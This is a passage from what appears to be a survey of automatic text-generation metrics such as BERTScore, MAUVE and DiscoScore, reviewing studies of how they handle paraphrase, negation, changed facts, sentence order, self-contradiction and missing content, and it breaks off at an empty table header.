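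Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, while others differ in meaning because words have been swapped, as in *flights from New York to Florida* and *flights from Florida to New York*. They scored 667 pairs based on Quora questions and measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685, or 0.693 with idf weighting, and BLEU reached 0.527. On ordinary Quora pairs without deliberate swaps, BERTScore had reached 0.761 and BLEU 0.707.

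So the vectors do capture some information about word order, and BLEU misses nearly all of it. But an AUC of 0.685 means that a non-paraphrase outscored a paraphrase in almost a third of the comparisons. And this was a favourable test, because the paraphrases in PAWS use much the same wording as the original sentences.

The same test included paraphrase classifiers trained by other researchers. A version of BERT trained only on ordinary Quora pairs scored 0.351 on PAWS, well below chance, apparently because it had learnt to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised its score to 0.831. BERT can evidently learn to separate swapped sentences from paraphrases when trained to, but comparing token vectors by cosine only partly separates them.

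Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated how strongly the scores depend on wording by fitting a linear regression that predicts a metric's score from four properties of a sentence pair: human-rated similarity in meaning, word overlap, similarity in grammatical structure, and a measure based on word forms. The weights are comparable because all variables were on a common scale. For BERTScore on translations, the weight was 0.61 for word overlap and 0.27 for rated meaning. On STSB, the weights were 0.67 and 0.12. The true imbalance may be smaller, because human ratings of single sentences are noisy, which tends to shrink the estimated weight of meaning.

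Kaster and colleagues then tested directly whether the metrics respond more to wording or to meaning. They took 1,452 news sentences, each with a paraphrase that professional translators had made as different as possible, and made a competing sentence by shuffling the nouns of the original. For *Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California*, the paraphrase was *A 13-year-old is injured by a shark while diving for lobsters in California*, and the shuffled version had the shark injuring someone "on dive lobster". The metrics clearly gave the shuffled sentences higher scores than the paraphrases. Many of the shuffled sentences are nonsense, which makes the result more striking but also means they aren't clean contradictions. On 100 sentences from PAWS, where the paraphrases shared nearly as many words with the original as the competing sentences did, the metrics scored the paraphrases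 slightly higher on average.

Hanna and Bojar's experiments on translations help explain this pattern. One experiment used German sentences that each contain a particular linguistic difficulty, with two correct English translations and one or two bad ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and the test was whether the other scored higher than every bad one. It did in 75.5% of cases with BERTScore and 36.2% with BLEU. Guessing would succeed in about 38% of cases, because most examples had two bad translations.

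BERTScore was correct on every example where the translation had used the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, but on only 42.9% of those where the difficulty lay in function words (grammatical words such as *not*, *or* and *if*). For example, if the reference is *You're crazy, aren't you?*, then *You're crazy, right?* is correct and *You're crazy, or?* is wrong, but all three have the same content words. The 42.9% figure is rough because the data set is small and some categories may contain only a handful of examples.

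Their next experiment used sentences with three English versions: a faulty machine translation, an edited version that corrected its errors, and an independent human translation. In what Hanna and Bojar call the easy comparison, the independent translation is the reference. The candidates are the faulty translation and its corrected version, which differ only where the editor fixed something. In the hard comparison, the corrected version is the reference. The candidates are the faulty translation, which shares most of its words with the reference, and the independent translation, which is correct but worded differently. In both comparisons, the correct candidate should score higher.

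| Error in the machine translation | Correct candidate scored higher, easy comparison | Correct candidate scored higher, hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong inflection | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

The easy comparison supports the reply about contextual embeddings. When two candidates are worded alike and one contains an error, BERTScore almost always gives the faulty one a lower score. The hard comparison shows that this penalty is usually too small to outweigh a difference in wording that doesn't change the meaning. Accuracy in the hard comparison rose with the number of errors in the translation, as expected if each error lowers the score slightly. BLEU was less accurate in both comparisons, and its accuracy in the hard one stayed below 13% for every type of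 error.

In a third experiment, on sentences from English learners' essays, BERTScore correctly ranked versions with more uncorrected mistakes lower. But sentences with five mistakes still averaged 0.812 against a corrected version, while two correct translations of the same sentence in the translation data averaged only 0.587. Both figures are rescaled, so the gap comes from the texts. A learner's sentence and its correction share most of their wording, unlike two independent translations.

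Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, reached a similar diagnosis with a much larger collection, 36,476 translation examples covering 68 kinds of error. They advise developers to rely less on overlap with the reference and more on the source sentence. Some of their examples contain conflicts that no comparison with a reference could reveal. In one, the baker fired by the manager is female in the German source, but the English reference has only *the baker*. Of the two candidate translations, *the female baker* and *the male baker*, the second contradicts the source but not the reference. So even if candidates close to the reference always agreed with it, they could still conflict with their context wherever the reference is less specific than that context.

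### Conclusions from negated medical evidence

Most of the errors in these translation tests are slips of wording or grammar. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) produced something closer to outright contradiction. They collected 81 published meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier studies on one question. They gave seven language models the title of each meta-analysis and the abstracts of the studies behind it, and asked them to write the conclusion, using the published one as the reference. In another condition, they systematically negated the factual claims in the abstracts. If the evidence originally showed that a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, the model would read that it doesn't.

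None of the models rejected the altered evidence. They wrote fluent conclusions that followed it and were therefore false. Three language models then scored every conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one, and Ha and colleagues also computed BERTScore.

| Model | Judges, true abstracts | Judges, negated abstracts | BERTScore, true abstracts | BERTScore, negated abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
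| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| o4-mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.17 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

The judges' scores fell by more than half for every model. BERTScore fell for Gemini Flash 2.5, stayed the same for Gemma, and rose for the other five, although no change exceeded the standard errors of about 0.01. Someone with only the BERTScores could not have told which conclusions came from the falsified evidence.

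This comparison is only as reliable as the automatic judges, so Ha and colleagues checked them against nine human annotators: three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with master's degrees in biohealth, most with about two years' experience. Three annotators scored each conclusion for 20 of the meta-analyses, using the judges' criteria. The correlation between the human and automatic scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. The judges were on average 0.10 to 0.31 points stricter, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, but for a single conclusion the two scores could easily differ by more than a point.

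The check covered only conclusions by Gemma and MedGemma, and none from negated abstracts, so nobody has confirmed the judges' low scores for negated abstracts, the condition that matters most here. Also, o4-mini was both a judge and one of the models being judged. Still, the drop in the judges' scores is unlikely to be an artefact. It averaged roughly 1.4 to 2.2 points, several times more than their average disagreement with people, and the design of the experiment gives an independent reason to expect false conclusions.

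But the BERTScores suggest a wider problem than negation. When Gemma wrote its conclusions without any abstracts, the judges' score fell from 2.58 to 1.77, while its BERTScore rose slightly, from 0.840 to 0.845. If these are raw scores from RoBERTa-large, 0.84 rescales to about 0.06, barely above the level of two unrelated sentences. Medical conclusions may vary so much in wording that differences in content barely affect the score.

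### Do newer embedding models separate a claim from its denial?

Cao tested eight embedding models that were newer than RoBERTa and had done well on a standard benchmark. The test compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with an automatically negated copy. One sentence was *Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity*, and people had rated its paraphrase, *Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity*, almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Of the nine models shown for this example, eight gave the negated copy a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

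That example is worse than average. Among pairs that people rated above 0.8, the paraphrase scored higher than the negated copy in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which still count as roughly equivalent, it scored higher in only about half. Cao's harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negations with antonyms, so that *not bad* may be the right match for *good*. The models had to pick the true paraphrase from three candidates, and they succeeded 59% of the time on average, against 33% for guessing. The best result, 82%, came from gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which is built on a large language model, but two other models of that type scored only 59% and 55%.

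Results can be much worse when the altered copy changes a fact instead of adding a negation. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model rewrite short texts in two ways. One version kept every fact but changed the style and length, while the other changed only a single fact, such as *magnesium* to *beryllium*. A small recent embedding model placed the false copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which put them at a disadvantage. But even the rewrites that had grown least had an average similarity 0.12 lower than that of the false copies.

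Tests on opinions gave similar results. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares a person's statement with two others, one that takes the opposite stance in the same vocabulary and one that takes the same stance in different words. Across 875 such sets, the statement with the same stance scored higher 48% of the time with the best of four encoders and 6% with the worst. Larger models did not always do better here either. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tests how often more than 25 models rank a consistent statement above an inconsistent one. The small Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did best, with 74% correct overall, but it got 57% when the inconsistent statement was a highly similar one. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which had come out ahead on code reviews, got 39% overall, and an eight-billion-parameter model from the Llama family got 22%.

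*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) raises a good objection to tests of this kind. People tend to write a reversal by editing a few words and a faithful restatement by changing nearly all of them. In examples written this way, the reversals shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original and the restatements about 6%. An encoder that is merely sensitive to wording will score worse than chance on such examples, making it look as if embeddings can't represent negation at all. When the examples included reversals and restatements with equal overlap, the AUC for telling them apart ranged from 0.44 to 0.815 depending on the encoder and the task, so some encoders did separate agreement from reversal while others did no better than guessing.

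The objection refutes the claim that embeddings don't capture negation, but it doesn't make premise 2 true, because researchers who score generated text can't control how many words it shares with the reference. A sentence copied from the source with one figure wrong will share nearly all its words with the reference, while a correct report of the same finding in the program's own words may share few. Both cases are ordinary, and when they occur together the score ranks the incorrect sentence above the correct one.

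In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) removed the advantage of shared wording in a different way, by comparing an English sentence and an altered copy of it with a translation of the original into another language. A translation of *The doctor believes the treatment works* should be closer to that sentence than to *The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works*. They tested a range of models on more than 275 languages. Added negations were easiest to detect. Swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its antonym and replacing it with a more general term (*penguin* with *bird*) were all harder, and no model was right every time. Accuracy also fell as the texts got longer, although only one sentence in each had changed. It was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one data set and about 16% lower in another, which fits the argument about dilution.

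Reversing one claim in a whole document may hardly change its similarity score. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed one claim in each document and compared how search systems scored the two versions for the same query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave the original the higher score in 56% of 47,054 pairs, and a recent model from the company Jina did so in 52% of 43,942. The typical difference was about 0.01. BM25, a traditional formula based on matching words, scored the original higher in 69% of its pairs, but it may have done better only because some edits removed words that occur in the query. Near-equal scores aren't necessarily a fault in a search engine, since both versions are still relevant to the query, but they are no use for detecting the reversed claim.

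Premise 2 holds on average for contradictions that aren't near-copies. Adeola also tested the unmodified embedding model on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral pairs and 0.30 for contradictions. People wrote these contradictions freely, and many describe a different activity or scene, so they differ from the first sentence in much more than one word. A low similarity can therefore reflect a contradiction, but a high score doesn't rule one out, because the contradictions that differ least from the reference are the most likely to be missed.

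### Information that the cosine leaves unused

The vectors seem to contain much of the information about negation even when the similarity score doesn't reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies encoders that match texts with images, reports that adding *not* shifts a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the vector's length. But the cosine sums contributions from every dimension, and if most of these reflect the topic, the topic dominates the sum.

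Cao used this by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negated copies, without retraining the models. Weights estimated from 1,000 examples raised average accuracy on SemAntoNeg from 59% to 75%. On the simpler test with negated copies, weights estimated in the same way raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. That drop is small, but the ratings mostly reflect agreement in topic, so a score that gives more weight to negation will tend to match them less well.

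Retraining can have a larger effect. In *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, an older encoder called MPNet improved from 64% to 98.5% after training on sets that paired consistent statements with contradictory ones of the same kind. The training covered one type of statement, so the gain may not carry over to others. Adeola's retrained model still placed the false copy closer than the faithful rewrite in most cases, although the share in which the faithful rewrite was closer rose from 0.4% to 29%.

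Adeola's model also got worse at other tasks. On SNLI, the difference in average cosine between entailment and contradiction pairs shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. A simple classifier that used the embeddings to sort pairs into entailment, neutral and contradiction dropped from 71% to 53% accuracy. For news summaries, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and expert ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Adeola traces this to the training goal. The model had learnt to place two texts close together only if they contain the same facts, so it penalised every omission. But a summary has to omit most of its source, and can do so without contradicting it.

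## Coherence within a text: order, self-contradiction and missing parts

Premise 3 is that a text that agrees with a good reference is also coherent. If agreement meant that the reference entailed everything in the candidate, the candidate couldn't contradict itself, because a consistent reference can't entail a contradiction. But a high score doesn't show entailment, since a text with one fact reversed can also get a high score. Coherence also depends on a sensible order and on having all the necessary parts.

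BERTScore's formula gives little reason to expect it to do much to "capture long-range dependencies" or account for subtle differences in order, although according to *YESciEval* it can do both.

### Self-contradiction has no term in the formula

BERTScore's formula compares tokens in the candidate only with tokens in the reference. It never compares two candidate tokens with each other, so it has no term for whether the end of a story contradicts its beginning.

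Suppose the reference is this four-sentence story: *Ines was an only child. She grew up in Porto. Last spring she opened a bakery. On Sundays she visits her cousin.* The candidate repeats it word for word, except that Ines visits her *brother*.

If each word and full stop is one token, both texts have 26. Suppose the 25 repeated tokens each have a similarity of 0.99 to their matches, and the best match for *brother* is *cousin*, at 0.88. Precision, recall and F1 are then all (25 × 0.99 + 0.88) / 26, or 0.986. The words *only* and *child* still have close matches because the reference contains the same opening.

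If both texts begin with *Ines was a shy child* instead, the candidate no longer contradicts itself, because a shy child can have a brother. But *brother* still matches *cousin* and every other word still matches its copy, so the score is again 0.986. In both cases, the small loss comes from the difference between *brother* and *cousin*, and the contradiction doesn't lower the score further.

Even that small loss can disappear if both texts also mention a neighbour who visits his own brother. The word *brother* in the sentence about Ines then has a close match in the reference, and greedy matching pairs the two words regardless of whose brother each one refers to.

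A contradiction can affect the score only indirectly, through the encoder's *attention*, which adjusts each token's vector using the other tokens in the text. *Brother* may get a slightly different vector in a story about an only child than in one about a shy child. But this difference lowers the score only if it moves the vector further from its match in the reference, and it could just as well move it closer. The encoder was trained to predict hidden words, not to separate the vectors of contradictory statements.

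### Sentence order

Order also affects the token vectors through the encoder. BERT and RoBERTa add a position vector to each token's own vector, so moving a sentence changes the vectors its tokens start with. The sentence also has new neighbours, which affect its vectors through attention. But the matching step then searches the whole reference for the most similar token to each one. A sentence moved from second place to last can still match its counterpart in second place, and the formula has no penalty for the distance between them.

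In *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions*, Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They had GPT-4o write instructions for 22 garments, then shuffled the steps for each garment, which made the instructions impossible to follow. For comparison, they developed a metric that does represent order. It turns the instructions into a tree that records which pieces of fabric the sewer joins at each stage, and compares that tree with trees for all the valid ways to assemble the garment.

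| Metric | Original order | Shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.127 | 0.126 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.377 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Tree score | 0.512 | 0.272 |

BERTScore fell by 0.003, while the tree score fell by almost half. ROUGE-L, a much older metric, fell more than BERTScore because its formula accounts for word order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-L in terms of the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

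Shuffling every step is an extreme form of damage, so Geiger and colleagues also counted the actual mistakes in 176 sets of generated instructions, including wrong, missing and misplaced steps, conflicting information and misused terms. BERTScore's correlation with the number of errors per step was −0.08, which wasn't statistically significant, while the tree score's was −0.60. However, the tree score works only for fairly simple garments, and the instructions have to name each piece by its label and join no more than two pieces per step.

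When order matters, it makes sense to score it separately. *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which systems put the steps of a clinical procedure in order and explain their choice. The organisers check the order directly for 80% of the final score and use BERTScore only on the written explanation, for the other 20%.

Long texts are another difficulty, because the default encoder reads only the first 510 tokens. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids this limit, but the encoder then processes one sentence at a time, so an earlier sentence can't affect a later one even through attention. Zhao, Strube and Eger (2022), in *DiscoScore*, object both to this method and to scoring all the sentences together as one text, because neither explicitly penalises incoherence between sentences. An encoder with a higher token limit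 avoids the cut-off but doesn't change the scoring formula.

### Stress tests on summaries and translations

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, ran a much wider range of stress tests. They scored a human-written text against other human-written texts, inserted a known error and scored it again. If the score didn't fall, the metric failed the test. They also increased the damage in steps, requiring the score to keep falling, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

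For summarisation, they used 100 news articles. For each article, the candidate was the original summary, usually three sentences long, and the references were ten summaries by other people. For translation, they used 1,000 German texts, mostly single sentences, and 100 paragraphs from Chinese versions of TED talks, which averaged seven sentences. Each text or paragraph had two human translations, one used as the candidate and the other as the reference.

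In the main set, He and colleagues used 18 kinds of error. Ten were fluency errors, such as missing articles or repeated words. The other eight were consistency errors, such as negated sentences, exchanged names, sentences replaced with irrelevant ones and switched pairs of sentences. BERTScore failed only the test for truncation, in which words are removed from the end of the text. It passed the tests for negation and sentence switching.

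This result is better than one might expect from the formula, but the test is lenient in two ways. First, any fall in score counts as a pass, however small, so the drop of 0.003 for the shuffled sewing instructions would have passed. He and colleagues note the same problem with ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs and barely fell when they switched sentences in the summaries.

The second is that the test compares a text only with a damaged copy of itself, as in Hanna and Bojar's easy comparison. He et al. did not measure whether the penalty for an error such as switched sentences is larger than the effect of harmless differences in wording.

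They also wrote a program that searched for damaging edits that BERTScore would hardly penalise. The edits it found often changed articles, numbers or pronouns. Replacing *seven* with *eight*, or *he* with *they*, even raised the score slightly in some sentences. Pronouns matter for coherence because they link a sentence to the people in earlier ones. But when He and colleagues applied such edits to the whole set of translations, BERTScore generally did penalise them, so these examples show that the weakness exists but not that it is common.

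### Missing parts

BERTScore's precision and F1 failed the truncation test on news summaries. As He and colleagues cut more from the end of each summary, recall fell but precision rose, and F1 did not fall as it should have. They suspect that summaries of the same article tend to resemble each other more at the beginning than at the end. Cutting the end would then remove the worst-matching words and raise the average match score of those that remain.

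Every metric passed the same test on the German translations. The two human translations of a sentence usually differed by only a few tokens, so almost every word had a close match in the reference, and leaving one out lowered the score.

He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Recall alone has the opposite weakness, though, because it doesn't penalise additions. When they submitted the entire news article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, and F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. (The negative value indicates that these scores are rescaled.)

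In *Sci2Pol* (2025), Wu, Furnas and colleagues evaluate how well language models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, short articles that explain research to policymakers. A brief has a title and four sections: the policy problem, findings, methods and policy implications. They took a brief that LLaMA-3.1-8B had written about central banks and climate risk, deleted its sections one by one from the end, and scored each version against the brief published by the researchers who wrote the original paper.

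| What remains of the brief | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.8644 | 0.8599 | 0.8689 |
| Title, problem, findings, methods (75%) | 0.8666 | 0.8612 | 0.8721 |
| Title, problem, findings (50%) | 0.8688 | 0.8551 | 0.8829 |
| Title, problem (25%) | 0.8489 | 0.8174 | 0.8828 |
| Title only | 0.8264 | 0.7839 | 0.8738 |

F1 was highest for the version without the methods and policy implications. A policymaker would presumably miss the implications most, but removing them raised all three scores.

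Recall could not have risen, even by this small amount (0.0013), if the vectors had stayed the same, because deleting words from the candidate leaves each reference word with fewer possible matches. The remaining words probably got slightly different vectors once the final section was no longer part of their context. If so, the indirect effect of attention gave the less complete text higher recall.

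Wu and colleagues conclude that BERTScore stays high even when large parts are missing. The first two deletions support this, but the last, which leaves only the title, supports it less. If these are raw scores from RoBERTa-large, with a baseline of about 0.83, the F1 rescales to 0.20 for the full brief, 0.23 for the half-length version and −0.02 for the title. On that scale, the title alone scores about the same as an unrelated sentence, although the drop looks trivial in the raw scores. The test covers only one brief, so it shows that BERTScore can stay high when parts are missing, but not how often this happens.

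The way researchers apply BERTScore can greatly affect the results, as a larger deletion test shows. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to delete 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in each of 4,973 workflows, which are lists of steps for carrying out a task. The average BERTScore fell from 0.81 at 10% to 0.68 at 30%, then rose to 0.72 at 50%. Scores on two metrics that compare the structure of the workflows fell almost in proportion to the number of missing steps.

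The rise in BERTScore came largely from the way Kanda and colleagues applied it. They compared the two workflows only up to the length of the shorter one. When half the steps were missing, they therefore compared an average of three steps, all from the start of the workflow, where the deletions had shifted steps the least. The result is little evidence of how BERTScore behaves on full texts, but anyone who trims two texts to the same length before scoring them could see a similar rise.

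### MAUVE and open-ended text

He and colleagues tested BERTScore only on summaries and translations, not on open-ended text such as stories. For open-ended text, they tested MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, and two measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. They used Wikipedia paragraphs of seven or eight sentences, with 1,000 as candidates and another 1,000 as references.

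MAUVE represents each text by the vector of its last token, taken by default from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens in every candidate with random ones. MAUVE's score dropped from 0.961 to 0.005 when the random tokens were at the end, but only to 0.898 when they were in the middle and 0.949 when they were at the beginning. With vectors from RoBERTa, the score dropped to 0.1 or less in all three cases. He et al. found that GPT-2's attention falls mostly on nearby tokens, so the last token's vector contains little information about the start of the paragraph.

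They then switched pairs of sentences, leaving the last sentence in place. One of the paragraphs describes a Norwegian criminal who joined the resistance after the German invasion of 1940. In the damaged version, he is in prison by the second sentence, and the invasion that led to this comes second to last. MAUVE failed this test with vectors from either GPT-2 or RoBERTa. It passed with ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect replaced words in a text. He and colleagues suspect that this training makes ELECTRA more sensitive to errors.

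In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged them in nine ways. They also added a control that He and colleagues lacked, using a language model to paraphrase the same passages without changing their claims or logic. A metric detects an error only if it responds more strongly to the damaged passages than to the paraphrases.

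They expressed each response in standard deviations from the average difference between two samples of undamaged human text. The table gives the results for the most severe version of five of the errors, with the paraphrases for comparison. The third metric compares collections using sentence embeddings from MiniLM, a small encoder. Liu and colleagues propose the fourth metric, CHORD.

| Change to the passages | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | Sentence embeddings | CHORD |
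|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 27.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Contradiction | 27.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 23.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Sentences in random order | 24.5 | 13.7 | −0.3 | 358 |
| Drift to another topic | 18.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 79.7 |
| Sentences from other documents | 44.9 | 76.2 | 62.5 | 1,082 |

With GPT-2, MAUVE responded strongly to contradictions, but it responded just as strongly to paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, the 27.6 could easily have looked like evidence that MAUVE detects contradiction. With ELECTRA, it responded to shuffled sentences, as He and colleagues had found, but not to contradictions. The sentence embeddings detected neither shuffling nor contradictions.

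CHORD gives each passage to a much larger language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt that asks for one word to describe it, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". It uses the vector that the model computes at the end of the prompt, not the answer, and measures how far the vectors of the generated texts are from those of the human texts. CHORD detected all nine errors.

Most of the improvement came from the vectors rather than the distance formula. Liu and colleagues found that CHORD's formula detected only three of the nine errors with vectors from GPT-2, while MAUVE's formula detected all nine with CHORD's vectors. So vectors can represent contradictions within a text, at least if they come from a large model with a suitable prompt. Smaller versions of Qwen responded only weakly to contradictions and reversed causes. But CHORD, like MAUVE, scores collections of texts, so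 it can't identify which story contradicts itself.

The main comparison by Liu and colleagues doesn't include BERTScore. So the case against using BERTScore to detect self-contradiction in stories is based on its formula and on tests with other kinds of text, not on a direct stress test.

### Incoherence that does lower the score

Premise 3 has a reasonable defence. A metric can detect incoherence without comparing a text's sentences with each other if incoherent texts also tend to differ from the reference. Suppose someone adds *The council raised parking fees in March* to an otherwise exact copy of the story about Ines. If each of its seven words has a best similarity of 0.80 and its full stop 0.99, precision falls by 0.039, from 0.99 to 0.951. This is about ten times the loss from changing *cousin* to *brother*.

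The experiments support this defence when the fault is irrelevant material. BERTScore passed the test in which He and colleagues replaced sentences with irrelevant ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, even the small sentence encoder responded strongly to sentences from other documents. Badly incoherent texts often include off-topic material, and comparing them with a coherent text on the same subject can reveal it.

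The defence is weaker for misplaced sentences, which keep nearly all their matches, and weakest for contradictions, which can consist entirely of words that belong in the story. It is also weaker for stories than for translations, because a sentence with no counterpart in the reference lowers precision as much as a mistake would, even if it fits the story well.

### DiscoScore

Zhao and colleagues argue that similarity metrics are not designed to target coherence. Their metric, DiscoScore, still compares a text with a reference but is meant to be sensitive to coherence. It draws on *centering theory*, a linguistic account of how a text keeps the reader's attention on certain people and things from one sentence to the next. The simplest version of the metric treats each noun as a possible focus of attention.

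One variant compares how the candidate and the reference use the nouns they share. For each noun, it adds up the contextual vectors of its occurrences in each text and measures the distance between the two sums. A noun that occurs five times in the candidate and once in the reference produces a large distance. The other variant links sentences that share a noun, more weakly the further apart they are. It mixes each sentence's vector with those of the later sentences linked to it, combines the results into one vector per text, and computes the cosine between the two vectors.

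Zhao and colleagues tested both on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings, by comparing each system's average scores. The Kendall correlation with the coherence ratings was 0.30 for BERTScore and 0.76 for the noun-based variant, so they ordered about 65% and 88% of system pairs correctly. The sentence-linking variant reached between 0.48 and 0.55. Two much older metrics, which count repeated and related words and use no reference, also did better than BERTScore, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.52.

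DiscoScore had no advantage when Zhao and colleagues compared individual summaries instead of systems. Its success with systems may also be due largely to repeated nouns. The machine-written summaries repeated their nouns more than the references did, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to needless repetition in poor summaries, and the noun-based variant responds to this repetition. That variant wouldn't detect the contradiction in the story about Ines. *Brother* doesn't occur in the reference, so the variant leaves it out of the comparison.

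Other coherence metrics are trained on artificial errors. Their developers shuffle or insert sentences and train a model to tell the damaged texts from the originals. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) cites earlier findings that such metrics can do well on artificial errors but poorly on texts that systems produce. One of the cited studies found only a low correlation with human judgements of summaries. This is also a reason to be cautious about stress tests, since a generated story is more likely to drop or contradict a detail from its opening than to have its sentences in random order.

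## Plausibility when many different answers are acceptable

A low score counts against a text only if premise 4 holds and consistent, plausible texts are close to the reference. This is a strong assumption for stories and conversations, which can usually continue in many ways that have little in common.

In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone calling the emergency services to report a break-in. In the reference, the operator asks when it happened. The operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt, whether the burglar is still in the house or what is missing, or could promise to send help. All these replies fit the call, but none means the same as the reference. Researchers call this the *one-to-many problem*.

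The problem grows quickly with length. Suppose a story needs three more sentences and each could sensibly go in five directions. There are then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 kinds of ending. A single reference covers one of them, and five references cover five, or 4%. An ending of any other kind scores lower on both precision and recall.

Similarity metrics can also make the opposite error with story endings, giving a high score to one that reuses the reference's wording but makes no sense after the story's opening.

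### The context is not an input

BERTScore doesn't use the prompt, the question or the earlier part of the story, so a given candidate and reference get the same score whatever came before them. The context can affect the score only through the reference, because the person who wrote the reference had read the context.

This fails for any fact that the reference doesn't reflect, like the baker's sex in the translation example from Amrhein and colleagues. Mara's story began on a dry July evening, and the reference might continue *the tram was full, so she walked*. One candidate adds *under a clear sky* and another adds *in the pouring rain*. Neither detail has a counterpart in the reference, so both lower precision, and the formula does not distinguish the detail that contradicts the story from the one that fits it. If the opening had described a wet evening instead, the clear sky would be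 the contradiction, but both scores would stay the same.

### A story with one fact changed

*Counterfactual story rewriting* tests this weakness by changing one fact in the context and requiring an ending that fits the change. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) introduced the task in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, along with a data set named TimeTravel. Crowdworkers took five-sentence stories about everyday life and replaced the second sentence of each with one that contradicts it, so that at least part of the ending no longer fitted. Other workers then edited the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. A program receives the original story and the new second sentence and has to make the same kind of edit. TimeTravel contains 29,849 human rewritings.

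*DTO* (Girard and Piccardi, 2026) prints one of these stories with several programs' attempts. Julie has never scored a goal, but she knows that today will be her day. In the original ending, Ashley passes her the ball, she kicks it into the net, and her first goal wins the game. The new second sentence puts Julie in the stands as a spectator. Most of the ending can stay, but somebody else has to take the shot. The human rewriter gave it to another teammate and kept nearly everything else.

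Given only instructions, GPT-4o wrote an ending in which Ashley takes the shot and Julie cheers from the stands as her team wins, which fits the new fact. After Girard and Piccardi showed it a similar story with its solution, GPT-4o kept the opening of the old ending, in which Ashley "passed her the ball and this was her chance". In this version, the shot goes wide and the game ends in a tie.

The second ending had the highest ROUGE-L of the four that Girard and Piccardi print, 66.66, compared with 58.18 for the first. It also scored better on BARTScore, while the two had almost the same BLEU score. Girard and Piccardi call the second ending wrong because of the tie, but a game can end in a tie while Julie watches it. The more serious fault is that *her* most naturally refers to Julie, who therefore receives a pass while sitting in the stands. The sentence with this fault also matches the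 reference most closely, since the human rewriter changed only a word or two of it.

### What the TimeTravel ratings showed

Qin and colleagues tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2. For 100 stories per version, two crowdworkers rated each ending from 1 to 3 on three questions: whether it kept to the story's first sentence, whether its plot was relevant to the original plot, and whether it respected the changed fact. The table shows the last two ratings for the five versions of the medium-sized GPT-2 and for endings by people. The first three versions in the table never received the original ending as input.

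| Author of the ending | Plot kept | Changed fact respected | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
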